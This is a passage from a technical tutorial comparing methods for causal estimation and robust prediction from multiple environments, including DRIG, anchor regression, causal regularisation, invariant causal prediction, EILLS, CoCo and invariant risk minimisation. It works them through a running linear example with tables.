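The prediction error is a weighted sum of noise terms, so the risk depends on the noise only through S, is linear in S, and never falls when S grows. The worst case is therefore S at its upper limit, where the risk is exactly the DRIG objective.

With equal weights, the objective in the running example is

R₁(b) + (γ/2)(R₄(b) − R₁(b))

which is the risk at v = 1 + 1.5γ. The solution is the least-squares vector for that environment:

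| γ | Imitated v | Coefficients | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | least squares in the reference environment |
| 1 | 2.5 | (0.71, 0.29) | least squares on pooled data |
| 2 | 4 | (0.80, 0.20) | group DRO |
| 6 | 10 | (0.91, 0.09) | |
| 42 | 64 | (0.985, 0.015) | NegDRO with γ = 20 |

Shen and colleagues prove that anchor regression is the special case of DRIG in which the environments differ only in their means. In one of their examples, the variance differs too. The second environment adds noise with mean 0.5 and variance 1 to the only covariate, so the disturbance has a mean square of 1.25. With equal weights and γ = 5, DRIG protects against disturbances with a mean square of up to 3.125. Anchor regression protects only up to 1.125, because it can magnify only the part that comes from the mean. The causal effect is 2, and a hidden confounder biases the regression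 slope upwards. DRIG estimates a coefficient of 2.12 and anchor regression 2.24.

#### What the reference environment contributes

With a reference environment, the DRIG objective is strictly convex for γ ≥ 1, so gradient descent finds its only minimum. Shen and colleagues also allow a weaker condition, in which one group of environments has sufficiently stronger interventions than another.

Without such an ordering, DRIG may no longer match gradients. For two equally weighted environments, its objective is the average risk plus (γ − 1)/2 times the absolute difference between the two risks. This is the NegDRO objective, with DRIG's γ equal to 2 plus twice NegDRO's γ. When one environment dominates, the difference in risk is never negative and is zero at β*, so the risks are equal at the same vectors where the gradients are equal. This is not true with variances of (4, 1) and (1, 4), and for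 large γ DRIG returns one of the same two wrong vectors as NegDRO.

The identity also holds for estimated risks, which affects the rate of convergence. Near β*, the two risks are almost equal, so the more disturbed environment may have the lower estimated risk by chance. DRIG then uses the wrong environment as the reference, and at large γ it converges as slowly as NegDRO. An analyst who knows which environment is undisturbed can fix the reference in advance. The objective is then quadratic, and its solution approaches the causal Dantzig as γ grows.

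#### When infinite γ is causal

As γ goes to infinity, the DRIG solution approaches the best predictor in the reference environment among the vectors that satisfy gradient matching. This limit equals β* if the interventions perturb the covariates in every direction and do not affect Y or the hidden variables.

In the running example, DRIG gives the same answers as NegDRO when the environments disturb only some covariates. Both methods recover the causal coefficient when the environments disturb only the symptom score and exposure has no hidden confounder, but not when the environments disturb only exposure.

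Interventions on Y change the limit. Suppose the noise variance of Y rises from 1 to 2 while v rises from 1 to 4. The robustness theorem still holds, because it allows interventions on every variable, but the limit is now (0.75, 0.25). This is the best rule for a future in which v keeps growing three times as fast as the noise variance of Y. The symptom score remains useful because it carries information about the growing noise in Y.

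### Causal regularisation

Kania and Wit (2022), in *Causal Regularization*, start from one undisturbed environment and one in which an unknown intervention has shifted the covariates. Write R₀ and R_A for the two risks. For any b, the worst-case risk over shifts up to 1 + τ times as strong as the observed one is

½(R_A(b) + R₀(b)) + ((1 + 2τ)/2)(R_A(b) − R₀(b))

"Strong" again refers to the matrix of second moments. Replacing 1 + 2τ with a penalty λ gives an estimator with a closed form:

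b_λ = (G₊ + λG_Δ)⁻¹(Z₊ + λZ_Δ)

The subscripts + and Δ stand for the sum and the difference of the two environments' moments. At λ = 0 this is least squares with equal weight on the two environments, and as λ grows it approaches the causal Dantzig. In the running example it corresponds to v = 2.5 + 1.5λ, so λ = γ − 1, where γ is DRIG's parameter.

For finite λ, the estimator is well defined even when the shift does not affect some covariates, because only G₊ has to be invertible. Kania and Wit show that the risk difference is (b − β*)ᵀG_Δ(b − β*), which is never negative in their setting. The penalty therefore pulls b towards the causal coefficient in the directions that the shift affects and does not constrain it in the others.

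Kennerberg and Wit (2023), in *Optimal worst-risk minimization in structural equation models with random coefficients*, extend the result to several shifted environments and allow shifts in Y. The structural coefficients may themselves vary at random, if they do so in the same way in every environment. In their decomposition, all the weight falls on the shifted environment with the highest risk. The worst-case risk simplifies to

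(1 + τ) max_e R_e(b) − τR₀(b)

where the maximum covers the shifted environments. The undisturbed environment has a negative weight, as the less risky environments do in NegDRO. Kennerberg and Wit prove that this objective has a unique minimiser, which the analyst can estimate consistently, except for a set of parameter values with zero volume.

#### A guarantee without a causal model

Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, drop the structural equations. Their prediction guarantee needs two environments with finite second moments. Neither environment has to be undisturbed, and the relationship between X and Y may be curved or differ between the two.

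Let M_e be the second-moment matrix of all the variables, covariates and outcome together, and let a = (b, −1). The risk is then R_e(b) = aᵀM_e a. Let s be a vector at which the two environments have equal gradients. The matrix G_Δ may now have negative eigenvalues, which would allow the risk difference to fall without limit in some directions. Berarducci and colleagues replace each eigenvalue with its absolute value, call the new matrix G_Δ⁺, and define

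R_Δ⁺(b) = (b − s)ᵀG_Δ⁺(b − s)

This penalty is convex, never negative, and zero exactly where the gradients match. It also has the form aᵀM_Δ⁺a for a suitable matrix M_Δ⁺. The rule protects against every distribution whose second-moment matrix M satisfies

M ⪯ ½(M₁ + M₂) + (γ/2)M_Δ⁺

The worst-risk decomposition states that the largest risk over this class is

½(R₁(b) + R₂(b)) + (γ/2)R_Δ⁺(b)

The proof has two steps.

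1. For any distribution in the class, multiply both sides of the condition by aᵀ on the left and a on the right. The left side becomes the risk of b and the right side becomes the expression above, so no risk in the class can exceed it.
2. A normal distribution with mean zero whose second-moment matrix equals the right side belongs to the class. Its risk is exactly the expression above, so the bound is attained.

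When the environments have variances (4, 1) and (1, 4), Kania and Wit's original objective is unbounded below for large λ. Taking absolute values fixes this by making the objective convex. At γ = 20 the minimiser is (0.986, 0.037), and it approaches (1, 0) as γ grows.

| Method, with a large penalty where it has one | Optimisation | What the environments must provide | Result for (4, 1) and (1, 4) |
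|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Dantzig | linear equations | an invertible G_Δ | (1, 0) |
| Anchor regression | convex | differences in means | (0.71, 0.29) |
| DRIG | convex with a reference environment | a least disturbed environment | (1, 1/6) or (2/3, 1/6) |
| Berarducci and colleagues | convex | a vector with equal gradients | (1, 0) |
| NegDRO | generally non-convex | the dominance condition | (1, 1/6) or (2/3, 1/6) |

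The guarantee's relevance depends on the class of distributions it covers. The matrix M_Δ⁺ describes disturbances that move the covariates by some amount D and the outcome by s·D. If s is the causal coefficient, interventions on the covariates have exactly this effect. If it isn't, the class may consist largely of distributions that nobody will encounter.

Berarducci and colleagues add two assumptions to interpret s causally. The average of Y given its direct causes must be linear and the same in every environment, and inner-product invariance must hold at β*. If G_Δ is also invertible, s equals β*. This equality follows algebraically from the second assumption, because subtracting the two environments' moments gives G_Δβ* = Z_Δ.

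They also give an example in which these assumptions fail. A hidden variable affects both Y and its cause X₁, X₂ is an effect of Y, and the second environment shifts Y as well as the covariates. The causal coefficient is (1, 0), but the estimate approaches (0.44, −0.92) as γ grows.

### How to choose γ

For prediction, γ should reflect how strong future disturbances will be. If the clinic in the running example expects v to reach 10, it should use DRIG with γ = 6. When there are no data from the new setting, Shen and colleagues advise using subject knowledge to choose γ, just as an analyst must choose the radius of a Wasserstein ball.

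Data from the new setting can replace some of that judgement. Shen and colleagues consider a hospital that wants to predict patients' heart rates 48 hours after admission to intensive care. The hospital has the admission measurements immediately but must wait two days for the outcomes. An extension of DRIG calibrates the penalty using the new covariates and any outcomes already recorded. In the running example, the covariates alone would be enough, because the variance of exposure is v.

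Choosing γ by cross-validating the average prediction error in the same environments favours the pooled solution, because that solution minimises the average risk. Berarducci and colleagues instead choose the γ with the smallest R_Δ⁺ on held-out data. With unlimited data this criterion would always favour the largest γ, since R_Δ⁺ measures the distance from the gradient-matching solution. In two of their simulations without interventions on Y, it selected the largest value available, 30. A smaller choice means that sampling error has made that solution hard to estimate, and does not indicate how strong future disturbances will be. For example, the selected γ fell from 1.93 to 0.28 after they reduced a single-cell dataset to 100 cells per environment.

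A γ chosen for prediction generally leaves the causal estimate biased. Like the reweighted regressions described earlier, the penalised solution under additive interventions is biased at every finite γ unless least squares is already correct. At γ = 6, the coefficient on the symptom score is 0.091, and more data from the same environments wouldn't reduce it. With 10,000 observations in each environment, its standard error is about 0.006, so a significance test would almost certainly declare the score relevant. The score is relevant for prediction up to v = 10, but it has no effect on the illness.

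A finite γ can still be sensible for causal estimation when the sample is small. With 100 observations per environment, the causal Dantzig's standard error for the score is about 0.1, and accepting a small bias may reduce the total error. But γ must then increase with the sample size, whereas a γ chosen for prediction should be based on the expected disturbances and stay fixed as the sample grows.

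## How does invariant causal prediction relate to this?

The methods described so far return a coefficient vector even when the environments are too similar to determine the causal one. Invariant causal prediction (ICP), which predates most of them, instead returns a list of covariates that it identifies as causes. The list may be empty, and the probability that it includes a covariate that is not a cause has a guaranteed upper bound.

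*Causal inference by using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2016) assumes that the noise in the equation for Y is independent of the direct causes of Y and has the same distribution in every environment. The distribution of Y given its direct causes is then the same in every environment. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) looks for subsets of the covariates such that the distribution of Y given the subset is the same in every environment.

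### The procedure

The analyst chooses a significance level α, such as 0.05, and then takes three steps.

1. For every subset S of the covariates, including the empty set, test the following hypothesis: in every environment, Y is the same linear function of the covariates in S, plus noise that is independent of them and has the same distribution everywhere.
2. List the covariates that belong to every accepted subset, meaning every subset that the test does not reject.
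3. For each accepted subset, compute a 1 − α confidence region for the regression coefficients from the pooled data, with zeros for covariates outside the subset. The union of these regions is the confidence set for the causal coefficient.

The running example has four subsets:

| Subset | Coefficients at v = 1 | Coefficients at v = 4 | Residual variance at v = 1 | Residual variance at v = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
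| none | – | – | 2 | 5 |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 2.22 |
| X₁ and X₂ | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Only the second row is the same in both environments, so with enough data ICP accepts only {X₁} and lists exposure as a cause.

Peters and colleagues propose two tests for step 1. Method I leaves out one environment at a time, fits the regression to the others, and checks whether the fitted regression predicts the omitted environment as well as it should. Method II fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the means and variances of its residuals across environments. Method II is faster, but it can miss a change in the coefficients.

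*Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) gives an example. Let Y = X₁ + noise and X₂ = X₁ + U, where the variances of X₁ and U are 1 and 4 in one environment and 4 and 1 in the other. The slope of Y on X₂ is 0.2 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second. The pooled slope of 0.5 leaves residuals with the same variance in both, so Method II accepts {X₂} as well as {X₁}. These subsets have no covariate in common, so the list is empty. Method I would detect the change in slope in large samples. Ignoring the noise in Y, the slope of 0.8 gives an error variance of 0.8 in the second environment, where it was fitted, but 2.6 in the first.

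### The guarantee

With probability at least 1 − α, every covariate on the list is a direct cause of Y. This is because one of the subsets in step 1 is the true set of causes, S*. The hypothesis is true for S*, so a valid test accepts S* with probability at least 1 − α. The list contains only covariates that belong to all the accepted subsets, so if S* is accepted, every listed covariate belongs to S*.

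The argument uses only the test of S*, so the analyst doesn't need to correct for the number of subsets. Accepting a wrong subset can only shorten the list. The confidence set for the coefficients contains β* with probability at least 1 − 2α, because the test may reject S* or the confidence region for S* may miss β*.

The guarantee holds even when the environments are uninformative. Suppose v = 1 in both environments of the running example. All four subsets, including the empty one, then satisfy the hypothesis, so the list is usually empty. The confidence set is wide, with values near 0, 0.5 and 0.67 for the symptom score and near 0, 0.5 and 1 for exposure. From the same two populations, NegDRO and DRIG return (0.5, 0.5) for every γ, and a reader can't tell from that answer that the second environment added no information.

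Peters and colleagues also show when ICP finds all the causes, given enough data. In a linear Gaussian system, intervening on each covariate separately is enough, either by fixing it at a value other than its usual mean or by changing its noise. A single environment that independently changes the noise of every covariate is also enough, if there are undisturbed data for comparison. One intervention on one covariate is generally enough if that covariate is a direct cause of Y and every other direct cause of Y affects it directly.

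ICP can also return an empty list when the data do contain causal information. In the earlier chain from T to M to Y, suppose the environments disturb only T. Then the regressions of Y on T and of Y on M are both invariant, but the empty set is not, because the variance of Y changes. Under the method's assumptions, at least one of T and M must therefore be a cause, but ICP lists neither because {T} and {M} have no covariate in common.

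### When a hidden confounder affects a cause

ICP tests whether a regression is invariant, but a hidden confounder can make the regression on the true causes vary. Suppose an unobserved variable gives the noise terms of X₁ and Y a covariance of 0.5 in the running example. The slope of Y on X₁ is then 1.5 at v = 1 and 1.125 at v = 4, as in the earlier one-covariate case. With enough data, the test rejects {X₁}, even though it is the true set of causes.

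ICP also rejects the other three subsets. With no covariates, the variance of Y rises from 3 to 6. With X₂ alone, the slope falls from 0.75 to 0.6, and with both covariates, the coefficients change from (0.86, 0.43) to (0.91, 0.19). No subset remains, so ICP returns an empty list by convention. The list contains no false causes, but it misses the effect of exposure.

Matching risks or gradients still gives (1, 0), because the confounding is the same in both environments and cancels from the differences.

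Under confounding, the test might reject the true causes but accept some other subset, so the list isn't always empty. Peters and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, there is in that case also an invariant subset that contains only direct or indirect causes of Y. With high probability, the list therefore contains no effects of Y, although it may include an indirect cause.

They also propose a version of ICP for hidden confounders. It tests whether some coefficient vector b supported on S gives Y − b·X the same distribution in every environment, without requiring that residual to be independent of the covariates. The guarantee still holds, but regression no longer finds the right b, and the time needed to search a grid of candidate values grows exponentially with the number of covariates. When all the variables are Gaussian with mean zero, the variance of the residual determines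 its distribution, so the hypothesis becomes the equal-risk condition, which NegDRO tackles by optimisation instead of a grid search.

### Which invariances imply which

ICP requires the whole distribution of Y given its causes to stay the same across environments. This implies that the conditional mean and the residual variance stay the same. In a linear model, the same conditional mean implies the same least-squares coefficients on the causes. The converses don't hold in general. For example, the conditional mean can stay the same while the residual variance changes, and two environments can have the same least-squares line but different curved relationships.

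Some of these differences disappear when the variables are jointly Gaussian. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, note that the least-squares coefficients then determine the conditional mean. Together with the residual variance, they determine the whole conditional distribution.

The causal Dantzig's condition, inner-product invariance, doesn't fit this order because it also applies to the effects of Y. Suppose v stays at 1 but the symptom score becomes twice as sensitive to the illness, so that X₂ = 2Y + ε₂. The distribution of severity given exposure is unchanged, but the average product of X₂ and ε_Y rises from 1 to 2. The causal Dantzig then estimates (2, 0).

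NegDRO also fails in this example, although the causal coefficient still has a risk of 1 in both environments. The vector (0.5, 0.5) has a risk of 0.5 in both, so NegDRO returns it for every γ. The change in sensitivity isn't an additive intervention, and equal risk no longer identifies the causal coefficient.

| What stays the same at β* | With a hidden confounder of X₁ | When the noise variance of Y changes | When the score's sensitivity changes |
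|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of Y given its causes | fails | fails | holds |
| Mean of Y given its causes | fails | holds | holds |
| Residual variance | holds | fails | holds |
| Average product of residual and each covariate | holds | fails | fails |

The second column refers to additive interventions, as in the confounded example. An example for the third is the earlier case in which the noise variance of Y rises from 1 to 2 while v rises from 1 to 4. The regression of Y on X₁ still has slope 1 in both environments, so a method that compares only coefficients can recover (1, 0), whereas the causal Dantzig and NegDRO with a large γ both give (0.75, 0.25).

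An analyst therefore has to decide which assumption is more likely to be violated. Methods that compare regressions will fail if hidden variables affect both Y and its causes. Methods that rely on additive interventions will fail if the environments change the noise of Y or the way Y affects other variables.

### EILLS

Environment invariant linear least squares (EILLS), the method of Fan and colleagues, turns the search for an invariant subset into an optimisation problem. It minimises

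Σ_e R_e(b) + γ Σ_{j: b_j ≠ 0} Σ_e (E[X_jᵉ(Yᵉ − b·Xᵉ)])²

The second term is zero only if, in every environment, the residual is uncorrelated with every covariate that has a non-zero coefficient. In that case, b is the least-squares vector for those covariates in every environment. The penalty excludes covariates with a zero coefficient, so the symptom score's correlation with the residual doesn't add to it at (1, 0). The zero vector also has no penalty, but its total risk in the running example is 7, compared with 2 for (1, 0).

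In the running example, the solution stays near (0.72, 0.26) as γ rises from 1 to about 1.85, then jumps to exactly (1, 0). NegDRO and DRIG only approach the causal coefficient as γ grows without limit. The less the environments differ, the larger γ must be. Fan and colleagues use the example of photographs in which cows mostly stand on grass and camels on sand. If 90% of the photographs in one dataset and 60% in another fit this pattern, a moderate γ is enough, but 90% and 89% require a much larger one.

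The main identification condition is that if a subset of covariates includes one that is correlated with the noise of Y on average across the environments, the subset's least-squares coefficients differ between at least two environments. If this condition holds and γ is large enough, the estimation error falls like n^(−1/2), the usual rate for linear regression.

EILLS and ICP fail in different ways when the environments are less informative. The table gives the results for the running example with unlimited data and a large γ, where v₁ and v₂ are the noise variances of exposure and the score:

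| Environments (v₁, v₂) | Subsets that ICP accepts | ICP lists | EILLS returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (4, 4) | {X₁} | X₁ | (1, 0) |
| (4, 1) and (1, 4) | {X₁} | X₁ | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) and (4, 1) | {X₁}, {X₁, X₂} | X₁ | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (1, 1) and (1, 4) | none of the covariates, {X₁} | nothing | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) twice | all four | nothing | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (1, 1) and (4, 4), X₁ confounded | no subset | nothing | (0, 0) |

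When the environments disturb only exposure, ICP correctly lists it as the only cause but can't determine whether its effect is 0.5 or 1. EILLS chooses the invariant vector with the lowest risk, and that vector includes the symptom score. When the environments disturb only the score, choosing the lowest risk helps EILLS find the effect of exposure, whereas ICP also accepts the empty set and so lists no causes.

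Gu and colleagues describe what each method selects with unlimited data. When the assumptions hold, the ICP list contains only true causes of Y, but may omit some or all of them. The set that EILLS selects contains all the causes, but may also contain effects of Y and other causes of those effects. EILLS excludes an effect of Y if the environments intervene on it sufficiently.

The last row of the table shows the danger of an estimator that always returns a number. In the confounded example, EILLS returns about (1.15, 0) for γ between 1 and about 54. Above that, it returns (0, 0), because the penalty outweighs everything else and only the zero vector avoids it. An analyst could easily mistake this estimate for evidence that exposure has no effect.

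### CoCo

In *Optimization-based Causal Estimation from Heterogeneous Environments*, Yin, Wang and Blei (2023) derive a similar criterion, constrained causal optimisation (CoCo), from an idealised problem. If we knew which covariates were causes, we could minimise the risk while holding all the other coefficients at zero, and the solution would be β*.

At that solution, the directional derivative of the risk (its rate of change along a given direction) must be zero in every direction the constraints allow. Those directions change only the coefficients of the causes. The derivative with respect to each causal coefficient is therefore zero, while the derivatives with respect to the others can take any value. Written for all the covariates at once, the condition is

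∇R_e(β*) ∘ β* = 0

where ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A covariate that isn't a cause satisfies this automatically, because its coefficient is zero. We don't know β*, so CoCo replaces it with the candidate b and minimises the average length of the resulting vector:

(1/|E|) Σ_e ‖∇R_e(b) ∘ b‖

In a single environment, every subset of the covariates supplies a solution, namely its own least-squares vector. In the running example these are:

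- (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 0.67) and (0.5, 0.5) at v = 1
- (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 0.56) and (0.8, 0.2) at v = 4

Only (0, 0) and (1, 0) appear in both lists. Yin and colleagues offer two ways to exclude the zero vector. If the analyst knows that some covariate is independent of the noise of Y, the objective can require the derivative for that covariate to be zero whatever its coefficient. Knowing this about exposure would exclude (0, 0), because exposure is correlated with Y. Otherwise, the analyst can add a small multiple of the risk to the objective and gradually reduce that multiple during the optimisation.

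CoCo identifies the causal coefficient if all invariant subsets that contain every covariate known to be independent of the noise have the same coefficient vector. This condition can fail harmlessly when Y has two independent causes with mean zero. Leaving one out doesn't change the coefficient of the other, so each cause also forms an invariant subset by itself. Yin and colleagues therefore give a weaker condition under which CoCo identifies only the effects of the covariates known to be independent of the noise.

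Checking either condition directly means running regressions on many subsets. A check that needs less computation uses the average products of the known covariates with all the covariates. The analyst stacks these products from every environment into a matrix. The weaker condition holds if the columns of the matrix are linearly independent, but it can also hold when they are not. In the running example, with exposure as the known covariate, the rows are (1, 1) and (4, 4). The columns are identical, so the check fails even though CoCo identifies the effect of exposure.

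Like EILLS, CoCo relies on the conditional mean of Y, so the noise variance may differ between environments. Yin and colleagues point out that this weaker assumption requires more interventions than ICP does. When each environment fixes one covariate, their result needs two interventions per covariate, while ICP needs only one.

### Neural networks and curved relationships

EILLS and CoCo check only whether the residual is correlated with the covariates themselves. A prediction rule equals the conditional mean of Y given a subset of covariates only if its residual is uncorrelated with every function of those covariates. Fan and colleagues suggest adding a few such functions, such as squares or cosines, to the penalty.

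*Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024), by Gu, Fang, Bühlmann and Fan, uses neural networks to look for these functions. Its method, focused adversarial invariance regularisation (FAIR), trains a prediction network against one opposing network per environment. Each opposing network is trained to find a function of the selected covariates that is correlated with the prediction errors, and the prediction network is trained to remove that correlation. If no such function remains, the prediction rule equals the conditional mean in every environment.

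FAIR also has to choose which covariates to use. To let gradient methods adjust this choice during training, it replaces each yes-or-no decision with a random weight between 0 and 1, and gradually forces the weights towards 0 or 1. The statistical theory shows that FAIR can find the invariant covariates without assuming a linear model, but only if the optimisation reaches the global minimum. Gu and colleagues write that this is not guaranteed.

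### Searching with a certificate

Zhang and colleagues return to linear models and require both the least-squares coefficients and the risks to be the same across environments. Using both conditions excludes more wrong subsets. Fan and colleagues give an example in which Y = X₁ + noise and X₂ = sY + noise, with s = 0.5 in the first environment and s = 2 in the second. If X₁ and the noise of Y each have variance 0.5 and the noise of X₂ has variance 1, the slope of Y on X₂ is 0.4 in both environments, so comparing coefficients can't exclude {X₂}. But its risk is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.2 in the second, so comparing risks excludes it. The risk of {X₁} is 0.5 in both.

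Zhang and colleagues score each subset of covariates by adding the squared differences between environments in the coefficients and in the risks. With equal weights, the scores in the running example are 9 for the empty set, 0 for {X₁}, 2.43 for {X₂} and 0.27 for both covariates.

The analyst estimates the causal coefficient by minimising the prediction error plus multiples of the score and of the number of covariates. In the chain from T to M to Y, both {T} and {M} have a score of zero, but M predicts Y better, so the analyst selects {M}. As with EILLS, favouring better predictors can lead the analyst to include an effect of Y when the environments don't disturb that effect.

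To test whether a covariate is a cause, the analyst finds the lowest score among the subsets that exclude it. In the running example, the minimum without exposure is 2.43, so every invariant subset must contain exposure. The minimum without the symptom score is 0, so there is no evidence that the symptom score is a cause. A bootstrap, which repeatedly reweights the observations at random, estimates how large the minimum could be by chance. The test is meant to give the same guarantee as ICP, but its error control holds only in large samples.

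Both problems are mixed-integer programs, which combine yes-or-no variables for the covariates with continuous variables for the coefficients. If the yes-or-no variables may take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes convex and easy to solve, and its minimum is a lower bound on the true one. The solver fixes some of the yes-or-no choices, computes this bound with the others left open, and discards every subset consistent with the fixed choices if the bound is no better than the best solution found so far. It can therefore prove that a solution is optimal without examining every subset. If it stops early, the gap between the best solution and the lower bound is the most that the solution could still improve.

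### Why the search is hard

With p covariates, ICP may have to test all 2ᵖ subsets, so Peters and colleagues suggest some shortcuts. The search can stop as soon as the test accepts the empty set, or two subsets with no covariates in common, because the list of causes must then be empty. The analyst can also limit the number of causes or remove unpromising covariates beforehand. To return a non-empty list, ICP must still test every subset that remains after these restrictions.

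Gu and colleagues asked whether a better algorithm could avoid this difficulty. They considered a simplified problem with two environments and unlimited data, so the covariances of all the variables are known exactly. The task is only to decide whether any subset has the same non-zero least-squares coefficients in both environments.

Gu and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard by showing that a fast method for solving it would also solve 3SAT. The task in 3SAT is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause in a logical formula, where a clause looks like "a or b or not c". They translate any such formula into two covariance matrices, so that each satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one invariant subset. If P ≠ NP, which is widely believed but unproved, no algorithm can solve every instance in time polynomial in the number of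 covariates.

The difficulty remains even when the data identify the answer, when each covariate is correlated with only a few others, and when every wrong subset varies greatly between environments. It also applies to the stronger invariance that ICP uses. Settling for an approximate answer doesn't help, because no polynomial-time method can guarantee a reasonable prediction error in every case. But the result concerns the worst case, so many real datasets may be much easier. Mixed-integer search is consistent with this result, since discarding groups of subsets often saves time, but not always.

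The causal Dantzig and NegDRO run in polynomial time because they solve a narrower problem. The causal Dantzig solves p linear equations in p unknowns. Under additive interventions, these equations hold for all the covariates at once, including those that are effects of Y, so there is no subset to find. The covariance matrices that Gu and colleagues construct from logical formulas don't generally have this structure. For NegDRO, additive interventions and the dominance condition rule out distant stationary points, so moving downhill is enough.

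Outside this class, the fast methods still run quickly but may give the wrong answer, as they did when the symptom score became twice as sensitive to the illness. Adding environments may not reveal the error. If the score is three times as sensitive as it was originally in a third environment, NegDRO with a large γ recovers (1, 0), but the causal Dantzig gives (2, 0) for every pair of environments, which might look like confirmation that (2, 0) is correct.

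Gu and colleagues propose a compromise that doesn't assume additive interventions. They add a penalty to pooled least squares, which is larger for covariates whose inclusion makes the predictions vary more between environments. A setting k limits the computation used to calculate these penalties. A small k is enough if the relationships among the covariates are simple in a particular sense. The largest k recovers the causal coefficient under the same conditions as EILLS, but takes exponential time.

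## How does invariant risk minimisation relate to this?

ICP, EILLS and CoCo all choose among measured covariates, so they need covariates that could plausibly be causes. In a photograph, a single pixel is rarely a cause of anything interesting, and a background that misleads a classifier is a pattern spread over thousands of pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) for data like this. IRM tries to learn a representation, a function that turns the raw inputs into new features, on which the same prediction rule is optimal in every environment.

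### The two-level objective

Write Φ for the representation and w for the rule that turns its output into a prediction. The full predictor w∘Φ applies Φ first and then w. IRM minimises

Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ)

subject to the constraint that, in every environment e, no other rule applied to Φ has a lower risk than w. The problem has two levels because each constraint is itself a minimisation.

With squared error, the best rule is the conditional mean of Y given the representation. The constraint therefore requires this mean to be the same in every environment, at all values of the representation that the environments share. In the running example, a representation that keeps only exposure satisfies the constraint, because the slope of Y on X₁ is 1 at both v = 1 and v = 4. Keeping both covariates violates it, because the best coefficients change from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2). Discarding both covariates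 also satisfies the constraint, but gives a much higher total risk.

### The practical version

To make the problem tractable, one might penalise the distance between w and the best rule in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this penalty works poorly. In the running example, let Φ(X) = (X₁, cX₂), where c scales the symptom score. The best rule on this representation is (v/(1 + v), 1/(c(1 + v))). Its second entry grows without limit as c approaches zero, so the penalty does too, even though c = 0 is the right answer.

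They therefore penalise the slope of the risk at w, which is zero exactly when w is optimal. They also fix w at the number 1. Without this, an algorithm could make the penalty as small as it liked by shrinking Φ and enlarging w to match, without changing a single prediction. The result is IRMv1, which minimises

Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ(dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²]

For a linear rule b, the derivative is b·∇R_e(b), which is zero when the prediction is uncorrelated with its error. CoCo requires the product of each coefficient and the risk's derivative with respect to that coefficient to be zero, whereas IRMv1 only requires these products to sum to zero.

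In the running example, with s = b₁ + b₂, the condition is

v[s(1 − s) − b₂²] + b₂(1 − b₂) = 0

If this holds at both v = 1 and v = 4, the square bracket and the last term must each be zero. The last term is zero only when b₂ = 0 or b₂ = 1, but b₂ = 1 would require s(1 − s) = 1, which has no real solution. The remaining solutions are (0, 0) and the causal coefficient (1, 0), which has the lower total risk. At λ = 100, IRMv1 returns about (0.99, 0.01).

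### Smallest worst risk, equal risk and the same optimal predictor

Equal risk and the same optimal predictor both lead to (1, 0) in the running example, so it is easy to mistake one for the other. Arjovsky and colleagues' example with changing outcome noise separates them:

X₁ = noise of variance σ²
Y = X₁ + noise of variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1

One environment has σ² = 10 and the other has σ² = 20. The slope of Y on X₁ is 1 in both, but each criterion now selects a different vector:

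| Criterion | Coefficients | Risk at σ² = 10 | Risk at σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest worst risk (group DRO) | (0.05, 0.95) | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Equal risk (NegDRO as γ grows) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Same optimal predictor (IRM) | (1, 0) | 10 | 20 |

The vector (0, 1) has equal risk across environments because X₂ differs from Y only by noise of variance 1, however much Y varies. It is the only vector with equal risk, and it attributes the whole effect to X₂, which is a consequence of Y. Only IRM recovers the causal coefficient in this example. Group DRO fails because it is still a reweighted regression.

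Which vector is best for prediction depends on what will change. If someone sets X₂ to a million, (0, 1) predicts very badly. If only σ² changes, (0, 1) always has a risk of 1, while the risk of the causal coefficient grows with σ² without limit. Eastwood and colleagues therefore recommend using invariant functions to find causes and invariant risks to get stable performance. They also note that a vector with equal risk across environments may not exist. For example, if the noise variances of Y and X₂ both rise, no linear rule has the same risk before and after, but the slope of Y on X₁ is still 1.

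### Hidden confounding

Under hidden confounding, the equal-risk approach has the advantage over IRM instead. In the confounded version of the running example, the causal coefficient still has a risk of 1 in both environments, so requiring equal risk identifies it. But the slope of Y on exposure differs between environments, so IRM's constraint excludes the causal coefficient, just as ICP rejected {X₁}.

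Only two linear rules, (0, 0) and about (1.20, −0.38), satisfy the constraint in both environments. IRM returns the second, which treats a high symptom score as a sign of milder illness. Its risks are 2.3 and 2.9, so it also predicts worse than the causal coefficient in both environments. If there are instead three environments, with one undisturbed, one disturbing only exposure and one disturbing only the score, (0, 0) is the only linear rule that satisfies the constraint.

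*Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (2020) reports the same problem in a simulation with a one-layer neural network, where both IRM and ordinary training gave biased coefficients when a hidden variable affected the data. The paper's alternative, DIRM, can in principle recover the causal coefficients because the environments shift both covariates.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) shows that confounding can take several forms in text classification. If the confounder's effect on the label varies between environments, no stable relationship exists, and IRM fails systematically. Even if every mechanism stays fixed, the best predictor can change when the confounder becomes more or less common. IRM then succeeds only if the text contains enough stable information about the label that does not depend on the confounder.

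### How many environments IRM needs

Arjovsky and colleagues prove an identification theorem for linear data. They assume that

Y = γ·Z₁ + ε, X = S(Z₁, Z₂)

where ε has mean zero and is independent of Z₁. The analyst sees only X, which the fixed matrix S produces by mixing Z₁ with other variables Z₂. These may be correlated with both Z₁ and ε in any way, and some linear function of X must recover Z₁.

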